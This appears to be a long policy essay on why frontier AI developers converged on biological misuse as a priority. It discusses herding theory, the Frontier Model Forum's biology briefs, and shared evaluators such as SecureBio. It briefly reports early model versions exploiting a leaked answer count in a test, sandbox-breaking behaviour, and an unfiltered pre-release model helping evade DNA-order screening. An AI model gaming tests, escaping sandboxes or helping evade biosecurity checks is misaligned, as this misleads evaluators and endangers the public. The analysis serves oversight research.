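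A herd can start after very few people have chosen. If each person's private signal is right 75% of the time, the third person ignores her own signal about 81% of the time, and about 16% of the time the first two have already started a herd in the wrong direction. Even after a thousand people, the chance that the group has settled on the right answer is only 81%, because choices made after a herd starts add no new information. Releasing public information an average of ten times over those thousand decisions raises the chance to 98%.

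The AI developers partly fit this model. They published their frameworks one after another, and the later two knew of the earlier general approach. But they also published some of their reasoning, and a framework conveys much more detail than a yes-or-no choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee (1991) that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the correct one. Finer choices reveal more of what each person privately believes. By the same logic, the details of a company's thresholds reveal more about its own thinking than the fact that biology is on its list.

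Herding should be strongest where a company knows least. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments by Deutsch and Gerard (1955) in which people who were less certain of their judgement were more easily influenced by others. AI companies presumably know more about computer security than about virology, so herding should be stronger on biology than on hacking. Their thresholds do agree more on biology than on cyberattacks, but most of the other explanations also fit that pattern.

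A herd formed in this way is fragile. Its members know that the crowd's choice rests on very little information, so one modest public finding can make them reconsider. If the developers have simply herded on biology, a credible finding that biological uplift is small should shift their priorities quickly.

Herding to protect a reputation would be harder to change. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in which managers imitate each other because they benefit from convincing someone else that they are right. An AI company that left biology out of its framework and then had a disaster would look much worse than a company that had made the same mistake as everybody else. A company might therefore keep biology as a top priority even if its own staff had become less worried.

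### Groupthink

The American psychologist Irving Janis set out his theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He compared failures of US foreign policy, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with better decisions such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that members of a close-knit group under pressure keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement, press dissenters to fall into line, and stop looking seriously at alternatives.

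The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, and later experiments gave mixed results, particularly on whether cohesion alone makes groups decide badly. Roderick Kramer, in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), used records that had since become public to argue that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson were driven more by political calculation than by a wish to preserve harmony among their advisers.

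Groupthink in Janis's sense is unlikely among three competing companies, but more plausible in a small circle of biosecurity specialists who advise all three. If the circle had groupthink, some members would privately doubt that biology should be a priority, critics would suffer socially or professionally, and nobody would have worked hard on the case for a different priority. The circle would also tend to explain away contrary evidence, whereas a rational herd would respond to it. Outsiders can't observe unspoken doubts, so the best evidence would be accounts from people who have left, or a record of what the circle declined to study. Smooth public agreement is equally consistent with groupthink and with a good argument that has convinced everyone.

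### Institutional imitation

Organisations can also grow alike without anybody changing their mind about the facts. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, and described three processes:

- Coercive: governments, or others on whom an organisation depends, press it to conform, or it conforms to seem legitimate.
- Mimetic: an organisation unsure what to do copies another that seems to know.
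- Normative: people with the same training and professional contacts bring the same standards to every organisation they work for.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike when they depend on centralised resources, when their goals are ambiguous and their technology uncertain, and when their field becomes more professional. The uncertainty condition clearly applies to frontier AI safety, where companies wrote their first thresholds before they had firm evidence that any model could reach them.

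Each process would leave different traces. If coercion is the cause, the developers should converge after a law or a government demand and diverge where the law leaves them free. If mimicry is the cause, later documents should reuse the structure and vocabulary of earlier ones, particularly on the dangers that companies understand least. If professional influence is the cause, similar ideas should appear wherever the same kinds of people work, even where no company has copied another's document.

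Mimicry is easy to confuse with herding because both involve copying. A company that herds believes the conclusion it copies, but one that imitates others to appear responsible need not, so its written policy may match theirs while its tests and spending differ. The developers' biological thresholds share words such as "significantly" but no measure of what those words mean, as one would expect if the companies had copied wording without agreeing on the substance. This is only weak evidence of mimicry, because careful people who agree on the substance also use vague words when they have no good measure.

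### Why panels collect estimates separately

One remedy for herding is to stop people from seeing each other's answers too early. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to a rule that stops the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Those few would have to use their own evidence, and everyone after them could learn from it, but some of the first few would decide without information that would have helped them.

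The Delphi method, developed at the American research institute RAND in the 1950s, applies a similar idea to expert panels. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to dissent from a senior colleague, and the first round records what each expert thought before hearing from the others.

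Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). In most of them, Delphi panels were more accurate than either a plain average of separate answers or ordinary group discussion. Discussion among experts helps, especially when they exchange reasons, but it is safer once they have committed to an answer.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see the others' estimates, but not their reasons, between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. An observer who treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy would have been misled, as the students were.

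Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) that groups in which everybody had equal influence became more accurate after members saw one another's estimates. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate. An adviser that all three AI developers consult could have a similar effect, although a company with its own research staff is better able to resist than a volunteer in an experiment.

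Nobody appears to have asked the three developers in 2023 to list their priorities without seeing one another's lists. The nearest substitute is what each had published or tested before it saw the others' frameworks. Only Anthropic published its framework before it could see a competitor's, but it had already worked with outside biosecurity experts.

### Two questions for every channel

Contact between the developers through the Frontier Model Forum, shared tests, advisory nonprofits, funders or former colleagues could have affected their misuse priorities.

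Agreement between developers means more when their shared advisers give them evidence as well as conclusions. A developer that receives an evaluator's test questions, data and known weaknesses is able to disagree, but one that receives only a verdict is being asked to defer. As Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it, people who can see the information behind earlier decisions can eventually correct a mistake, while people who see only the decisions may never do so. In biology, specialists have good reason to keep the details of a possible attack secret, so they may be able to share a conclusion safely but not the evidence for it. Outsiders then have little way to check the advice.

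Shared advice, a forum or a test can explain a developer's choice of biology only if it came before that choice. A later forum or test may still have made biology harder to drop. The order can differ between companies, since something that arrived in early 2024 came too late to shape Anthropic's or OpenAI's first framework but early enough to shape Google DeepMind's. Publication dates give only the latest possible date for a decision, because a company may have settled on biology months before it said so. Informal advice may also be older than any document that records it.

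## What the Frontier Model Forum does on biosecurity

Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discuss biological risk at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The Forum is probably not the origin of their shared priority, because all three companies had put biology in their safety frameworks before it published anything on the subject. It is more likely to have influenced how they test for biological risk, how much they tell outsiders about the results and perhaps how their models answer questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses.

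### Members, staff and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies were still its only members when it published its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* in December 2025. The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. It states in *Our mission* that its members' fees fund it and that it does not lobby.

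Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, previously ran an AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to the Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*. He answers to a board with one representative from each member. Anthropic's representative is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, and Google DeepMind's representative leads on policy and public affairs. Policy staff therefore oversee the Forum, although specialists do the biological work.

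In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an outside advisory board from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide its priorities. The Forum repeated the promise in an earlier version of its mission page, but the current version doesn't mention an advisory board. Such a board would have been well placed to ask whether biology deserved so much attention.

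The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules favour agreement to some extent, because a company that dismissed the risks of frontier models couldn't join. Under the criteria in the Forum's *Membership*, a company must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. The criteria don't mention biology, however.

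The Forum is small, with revenue of about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million for outside research. The four founding companies set the fund up in late 2023 with three philanthropic foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, ran it at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

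The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. Both rounds included biosecurity, and one grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The developers therefore helped pay for tests they could later use on their own models.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share sensitive information with one another. It covers weaknesses in models (such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and "capabilities of concern", including help with CBRN weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, under rules meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum planned to try the same arrangement with non-member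 developers.

### How the Forum writes a brief

The Forum has a biology workstream that holds "bi-monthly" meetings of specialists from inside and outside the member companies. They discuss how an attack might happen, how to test for it, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use. The Forum then writes up any points of agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, it publishes a text only after domain experts have reviewed it, because writing about AI and biological weapons can help an attacker.

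The Frontier Model Forum held discussions with people from universities, industry and government for its thresholds brief of May 2025. The Forum doesn't name them or describe asking anyone for a separate opinion beforehand, which a Delphi panel would have recorded. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether the experts already agreed before the discussions or came to agree through them.

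The Forum defaults to caution with biological findings when experts disagree. Many of the experts it consulted in early 2025 thought that evaluators should publish how they had strengthened a model for testing, for example by giving it extra tools. The Forum still put this information in a restricted category because there was not enough consensus to make it public, and it recorded the disagreement in a footnote.

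Once the Forum publishes a brief, others can cite it as the industry's view, and the Forum does so itself. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites two of the Forum's earlier biology briefs and states that "frontier AI developers" have identified tests for AI agents as a near-term biosecurity priority. The only source given is a document that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent, had published fifteen days earlier. The claim may well be true of the other developers, but a reader who treated the brief and the Google document as separate sources would be counting Google twice.

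### The biology briefs, 2024 to 2026

The Frontier Model Forum published its first biology brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, on 20 December 2024. The brief mainly standardised vocabulary. The Forum sorted tests by method: giving a model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), having experts red-team it, or comparing people who have the model with people who have only other resources (a controlled study). It also sorted them by whether they measure general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, or the ability to automate laboratory work. It divided hazardous knowledge by six stages of an attack, from the first idea to making the effects worse after release.

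These stages weren't new. The Forum credits OpenAI with a similar five-step scheme and lists related versions from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and from the WMDP benchmark. So the Forum took the vocabulary from a member and some outside researchers, then offered it to everybody.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) covers what evaluators should disclose about a biology test.

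| Who should see it | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, type of participants, main results and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, interpretation of the results, and how testers strengthened the model |
| Only people responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets |

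An evaluator can depart from the table if the results are unusually dangerous. For example, naming the tested model is normally good practice, but not if the test revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit.

The May 2025 brief on thresholds is best known for the "consensus" on help to people with little expertise. The Forum also recommended that developers judge a model on several kinds of evidence, since no single test is likely to settle whether it has crossed a threshold. It suggested checking whether the model is much better than other resources at steps where attackers tend to get stuck, such as obtaining materials or fixing a failed protocol. It warned that information alone may not be enough for an attacker without a laboratory or dangerous materials, so crossing the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. These procedures give companies less discretion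 than the word "significant" does, though each company still has to decide how to weigh the evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) sorts safeguards by function, from removing dangerous material from the training data to controlling who can use a model. One asterisk marks "consensus", meaning that every member's framework explicitly mentions the technique. Training a model to refuse requests has one asterisk, as does automatic monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers. Filtering the training data has two, which mark a technique that only some frameworks mention.

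Outsiders can learn less about biological safeguards from the consensus marks than they might expect because, as the Forum acknowledges, the frameworks describe safeguards in general and don't specify which ones suit biological risks. A single asterisk doesn't mean that six companies each tested a technique against biological misuse and found that it worked. The Forum also advises developers to combine safeguards that fail independently. This is good advice within a company, but if all six companies rely on similar techniques, a method that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat the others'.

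The Forum published no biology brief for the next year. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, dated 31 July 2026, considers AI agents (models that plan and carry out long tasks) working with specialised biological software. It warns that agents could let people with little training use software that currently takes expertise, and could help experts design something worse. The second danger widens the Forum's concern, since the earlier consensus covered only low-skilled attackers. The Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together, because each may seem safe alone, but it has not yet proposed a standard test or threshold for the combination.

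The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no later biology brief in September 2026. A brief on multilingual tests for CBRN and cyber risks came out a few weeks before the one on agents.

### Four criteria and OpenAI's five

The Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomy gives four features of the dangers that belong in a safety framework. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had announced five criteria for the company's own main list of dangers.

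| The Forum, June 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk | Net new |
| Severity and scale | Severe |
| Credibility | Plausible |
| Velocity and irreversibility | Instantaneous or irremediable |
| No equivalent | Measurable |

Four of the five criteria match closely. The Frontier Model Forum probably took the criteria from its members, including OpenAI, because OpenAI published first and the Forum describes its report as a survey of existing practice. But OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for their insights when it announced its criteria. The companies may have discussed them at the Forum before anyone published, so the order of publication doesn't establish who had the idea.

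The missing criterion makes a practical difference. OpenAI took nuclear weapons off its main list because it could not fully study the danger. A company applying only the Forum's criteria would not have that reason to remove them, and the Forum keeps nuclear weapons in the CBRN domain. The Forum also sets the scale of economic harm at tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI sets it at hundreds of billions. Two companies could therefore arrive at different priorities even though the two lists of criteria look almost the same.

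The report also identifies three domains on which it says consensus is emerging: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour. Its evidence is that every member's framework includes risks in at least two of them. This is a very loose test. All six members could pass it without sharing a single domain, and they could pass even if none of them covered CBRN, provided they all covered the other two. The Forum's May brief gave better evidence for biology, because it printed a biological threshold from each of the six companies.

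### What the dates rule out

The Forum's published briefs can't have led Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to choose biology, because the first brief on biology appeared seven months after the last of the three companies published its framework. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and named biological weapons as its first area of effort, the Forum was less than two months old and had no executive director. By the time OpenAI's framework came out that December, the Forum had published one brief, on red-teaming in general. It had added one more, on measuring the computing power used in training, by the time Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024.

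The companies were also studying biosecurity before they had a framework. The appendix to the Forum's first biology brief lists earlier biology tests by all three, including OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4. OpenAI released that model in March 2023, four months before the Forum was founded. Anthropic also worked with biosecurity experts before it had a framework.

Private conversations are harder to rule out. They could have begun with the Forum in July 2023, or while its founders were planning it. They are unlikely to have given Anthropic and OpenAI the priority, given both companies' earlier work, but could more easily have influenced Google DeepMind, whose framework came ten months after the Forum began. The AI Safety Fund had also started its first round of grants, which included money for biology tests, six weeks before that framework appeared. But Google helped pay for those grants, so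 it may equally have been interested already. Minutes of the early meetings, or attendees' recollections, would be much better evidence than the order of publication.

### What the Forum could have changed

Members evidently feel free to differ from the Forum. Its May 2025 brief does not seem to have standardised biological thresholds, since later versions of the frameworks did not move closer together. Google's wording moved further from the others, and Anthropic dropped its baseline of 2023 resources. OpenAI's framework dates from the month before the brief, so it is not evidence either way. Google also added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, three months after the Forum had left it off the list of consensus domains.

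Google cites Forum reports in its safety framework. These citations are good evidence that its staff have read the reports and consider them relevant, but not that the reports changed the company's views, particularly as the Forum drew on Google's own framework when writing some of them.

The Forum has more room to influence testing and disclosure. A company loses very little by adopting a shared name for a test or a shared list of things to report, and it gains results that others can compare with their own. But the companies' biology reports could then look alike even if their judgements about biology differed, so similar headings or omissions may not be signs of independent agreement.

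The Forum's least visible influence may be on how models answer questions. Under the information-sharing agreement, it has produced documents on "emerging practice" for answering biological and cyber questions that could serve good or bad purposes, along with datasets for testing those answers. When the Forum described these materials in February 2026, it had not published them. If several developers use the same documents, their models may start refusing the same questions about viruses, and outsiders could easily mistake this for companies independently reaching the same conclusion.

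The Forum may also have made it harder for its members to stop prioritizing biology, although it couldn't have created that priority in the first place. Five of the 18 issue briefs it had published by September 2026 are specifically about biology, more than are about any other misuse domain, and none is about persuasion. A company that became less worried about biology would still belong to a group with regular meetings, shared documents and grants on the subject.

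### Restricting what outsiders can read

The Forum worries about two kinds of harm from publishing biological findings. An "information hazard" arises when true information helps someone do damage. An "attention hazard" arises when publicity gives an attacker an idea they would not otherwise have had. Either is a good reason to keep some results private. For example, a detailed account of where a model helped and where it failed could show an attacker which parts of a plan to give to the model.

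Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The Forum recognises that disclosure lets other researchers repeat a study, compare methods and judge whether the findings are credible. Under its tiers, the public learns what kind of test a company ran and roughly how the model did, but not the full details of the attack the company has in mind. Whether a test score is worrying depends on those details. A biologist who thinks the companies underestimate the difficulty of growing or spreading a virus would need to see them to explain where the companies had gone wrong.

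The restrictions are likely to be tightest on the evidence that matters most for biology's place among the priorities. Some of the experts consulted argued that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model can't do something dangerous, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is sensible protection against attackers, but it leaves outsiders who suspect the companies of exaggerating biological risk with the least information about the findings they doubt.

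The tiers let other AI developers see restricted material. Anthropic could in principle examine OpenAI's threat model and reject it, which is better than having to trust OpenAI's verdict. This is less reassuring if every company in the trusted network already regards biology as a priority. The network can also include government agencies and selected researchers, so the Forum and its members could reduce the problem by admitting some qualified sceptics. Those sceptics could publish their overall judgement without revealing anything an attacker could use.

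### The case for pooling expertise

Few people understand dangerous pathogens, know how attackers might behave and can test a language model properly. If each developer worked alone, they would compete for many of the same specialists, and smaller companies might get very little of their time. At the Forum, one virologist can explain a mistake in a test to six companies at once. When one member finds a way around a safeguard, the others can fix theirs before an attacker tries it. Sharing knowledge this way has real benefits, even if it makes the companies' judgements less independent.

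In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI argued that working with experts and governments would "help surface issues that no single organization could catch alone". It had also consulted its own specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism when it first worked out what an attack might involve, so the Forum supplements OpenAI's own advice. How much it adds depends on whether its outside experts know things the companies don't, or are mostly people the companies would have consulted anyway.

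The Forum's work also benefits the public. Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for learning about frontier AI from industry. A joint brief can be more useful to them than six company statements that use different terms, as long as they don't count it as six independent opinions.

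Pooling evidence and warnings is easier to defend than pooling conclusions, because a company can test a competitor's jailbreak on its own model but can't check an agreed view of which danger matters most in the same way. The Forum could keep most of the benefits of cooperation by collecting each company's judgement separately before its meetings and publishing the disagreements afterwards, as it already did in a small way with its reporting tiers.

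*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, from The Information, reports that the three companies plan to launch a new standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The Forum's members can ignore a brief they disagree with, but if the new body had authority like FINRA's and set rules on biological risk, a developer would find it much harder to act on different priorities.

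## Evaluators and biology tests that developers share

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, writes biology tests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite. The tests came too late to explain why the three companies made biology a priority, but the companies now use them to help judge how dangerous their models are. A mistake in one test could therefore mislead all three companies.

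### Who tests whose models

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards (or model cards), which they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names several outside groups that worked on its biology tests. SecureBio tested the model before release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI write a private test of 60 questions. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, developed another test, and Velocity Bio, which makes laboratory assays for drug discovery, provided unpublished results for a third. OpenAI also had four private organisations look for jailbreaks but doesn't name them.

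The consulting firm Deloitte took over Gryphon in 2024. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Deloitte graded a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards. OpenAI's questions and Anthropic's grades may therefore come partly from the same specialists, even though the two companies' cards name different firms.

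*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. Mueller is SecureBio's executive director and Donoughe runs its AI work. The claim covers the tests as a group, so the five companies may not all have used the same one.

Other outside groups have tested the companies' recent models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the groups that tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November. METR has also evaluated OpenAI's models. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes Sequitur Research's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month. The test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the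 model could carry out alone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on three sets of hacking tests, including CyScenarioBench, which Anthropic has also used on Claude Opus 5.

| Outside organisation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Cites its tests | Tested GPT-6 Astra for biology | Cites its tests | Mueller and Donoughe; OpenAI |
| Deloitte, including the former Gryphon Scientific | Graded a 2025 biology trial | Gryphon helped write a biology test | | Future of Life Institute; OpenAI |
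| Sepal AI and Mercor | Supplied people for the 2025 trial | | | Future of Life Institute |
| Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio | | Supplied a biology test and data for another | | OpenAI |
| Sequitur Research | | Tested GPT-6.2 Astra on laboratory automation | | Turner |
| Frontier Design | Tested Mythos 5.2 | | | Help Net Security |
| METR | Tested Mythos 5.2 | Has tested its models | | Help Net Security; METR |
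| Irregular | Uses a test suite that Irregular also runs | Tested GPT-6 Astra for hacking | | Anthropic; Irregular |
| RAND, Signature Science and Red Queen Bio | | Not named among the Astra card's tests for severe risks | | OpenAI |
| Private jailbreak testers | | Four, names unknown | | OpenAI |

The table leaves out government institutes, some of which also test these models. A blank cell means only that the sources in that row report no tie. Most of the sources don't cover Google at all, so its nearly empty column doesn't show how many outside testers the company uses.

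SecureBio's work for OpenAI shows what an outside evaluator can change. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It found that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused to help evade the safety checks that companies run on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. (Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along.)

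SecureBio has some protection against pressure from its clients. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model but that SecureBio kept control of its own methods. Agreement between companies is informative, however, when they reach their judgements independently of each other. SecureBio's tests would link OpenAI's and Google's judgements even if SecureBio were entirely independent of both companies.

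### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can identify what went wrong in a virology experiment. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* records that the Forum's AI Safety Fund helped pay for the test.

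SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how its staff recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference to write the test. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. The test leaves out general biology methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

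In the format SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists test questions from the areas they said they knew best, and they averaged 22.1%.

| Model | Developer | When | VCT score |
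|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Anthropic | Reported in 2025 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Reported in 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | OpenAI | Reported in 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 57.8% |

In 2025 o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on the same questions. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later became the first model to beat all of them, and GPT-5.5 the second. SecureBio has since made a second version of the test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7%. It describes the changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities as mixed, without a distinct step up, so progress may have slowed.

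A shared test lets outsiders compare companies, but refusals make the comparison harder. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has three different scores on VCT. It scored 55.8% when OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI also reports 63.1%, which counts every refusal as correct to avoid underestimating the model. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and reported 57.8%, excluding the questions the model refused.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, but differs in which questions it will answer. Without any adjustment for refusals, it scored 78.3% on the test that Gryphon helped write, while Astra scored 63.3%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). If two rival companies had published those scores, readers would probably have concluded that one model knew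 a lot more biology than the other.

Comparisons between developers can be even worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on another SecureBio test, about especially dangerous human pathogens. Its high score on the rest is weak evidence of how it would have done on the whole test, because the questions a model is willing to answer may be easier. In October 2026, OpenAI also corrected a mistake in a SecureBio comparison, lowering Astra's score on a test of rare specialist knowledge from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not.

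### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Ho and Berg (June 2025) reviewed eight AI developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They sorted the tests in each company's latest model card by type, counting a test as a benchmark if it had closed-ended questions that a computer could grade.

| Developer and model | Biology tests | Benchmarks | Share |
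|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The shares are based on very few tests. OpenAI's share would have been 75% if Ho and Berg had included an open-ended test that the company graded automatically. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the same number of benchmarks, and Anthropic's share is lower only because it ran more tests of other kinds. Of the other five developers, Meta reported biological testing but gave hardly any details, and Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any.

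The three most common benchmarks were VCT, parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). LAB-Bench measures whether a model would be a useful research assistant in biology. In one part, FutureHouse put artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubted that this was relevant, since a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They thought many of these questions resembled a science quiz. They considered VCT much more informative than either, and it was the only one of the three on which models still had plenty of room to improve.

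Public benchmarks at least let outsiders notice mistakes. Because its model had beaten the experts on VCT, Anthropic had described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that models had nearly reached the highest possible score. Ho and Berg pointed out that the best recorded score was then only 43.8%.

Ho and Berg could say very little about the remaining tests. For example, Anthropic set the danger level for its acquisition trial at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the danger level was 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain in the card whether a score above 100% was possible. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous information from attackers, but the range of possible scores would hardly help them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also notes that several developers share many details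 privately with outside bodies such as government institutes.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger. It is hard to infer from their review how independent the companies' tests were, because overlap was visible only in the public benchmarks, which were half of OpenAI's tests and fewer than half of Anthropic's. The private tests could have been completely different from one another, or the same few consultants could have written most of them.

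### What has changed since June 2025

In 2025, Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear danger level for any individual test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card now gives one for each test the company uses to judge whether a model has reached its High or Critical threshold. Astra scored above the danger level on three of the four High tests and below it on all four current Critical tests.

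OpenAI has also replaced some weak tests. Two of its older Critical tests had obvious faults. In one, the name of a setting in the test environment revealed the number of correct answers, and some early versions of the model detected this. In three new tests, models predict the unpublished results of real experiments, so they can't have read the answers during training.

The danger levels on those three tests depend partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on what a Critical model might do. OpenAI doesn't name any of these people. If some of them also advise Anthropic or Google, the companies' danger levels draw partly on the same experts, and a table of evaluators wouldn't show this.

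Anthropic has put more weight on exercises with skilled people. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes the company's latest card on a study in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no team's plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have met it.

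Developers still use the older kind of test alongside these. An Anthropic card that was online in January 2026 still listed part of LAB-Bench and a virology test with images, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests because models may have saturated them. VCT isn't one of the two, so if OpenAI retires them, it will rely more on SecureBio's questions.

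Besides testing models itself, SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, according to Mueller and Donoughe. It has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data, and several leading models were designed with the help of these lists. Two companies' models could therefore lack knowledge of the same subjects because both companies used the same list. An outsider who found the same gaps in both models might easily assume that each company had decided separately what was dangerous.

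### How a shared test spreads a mistake

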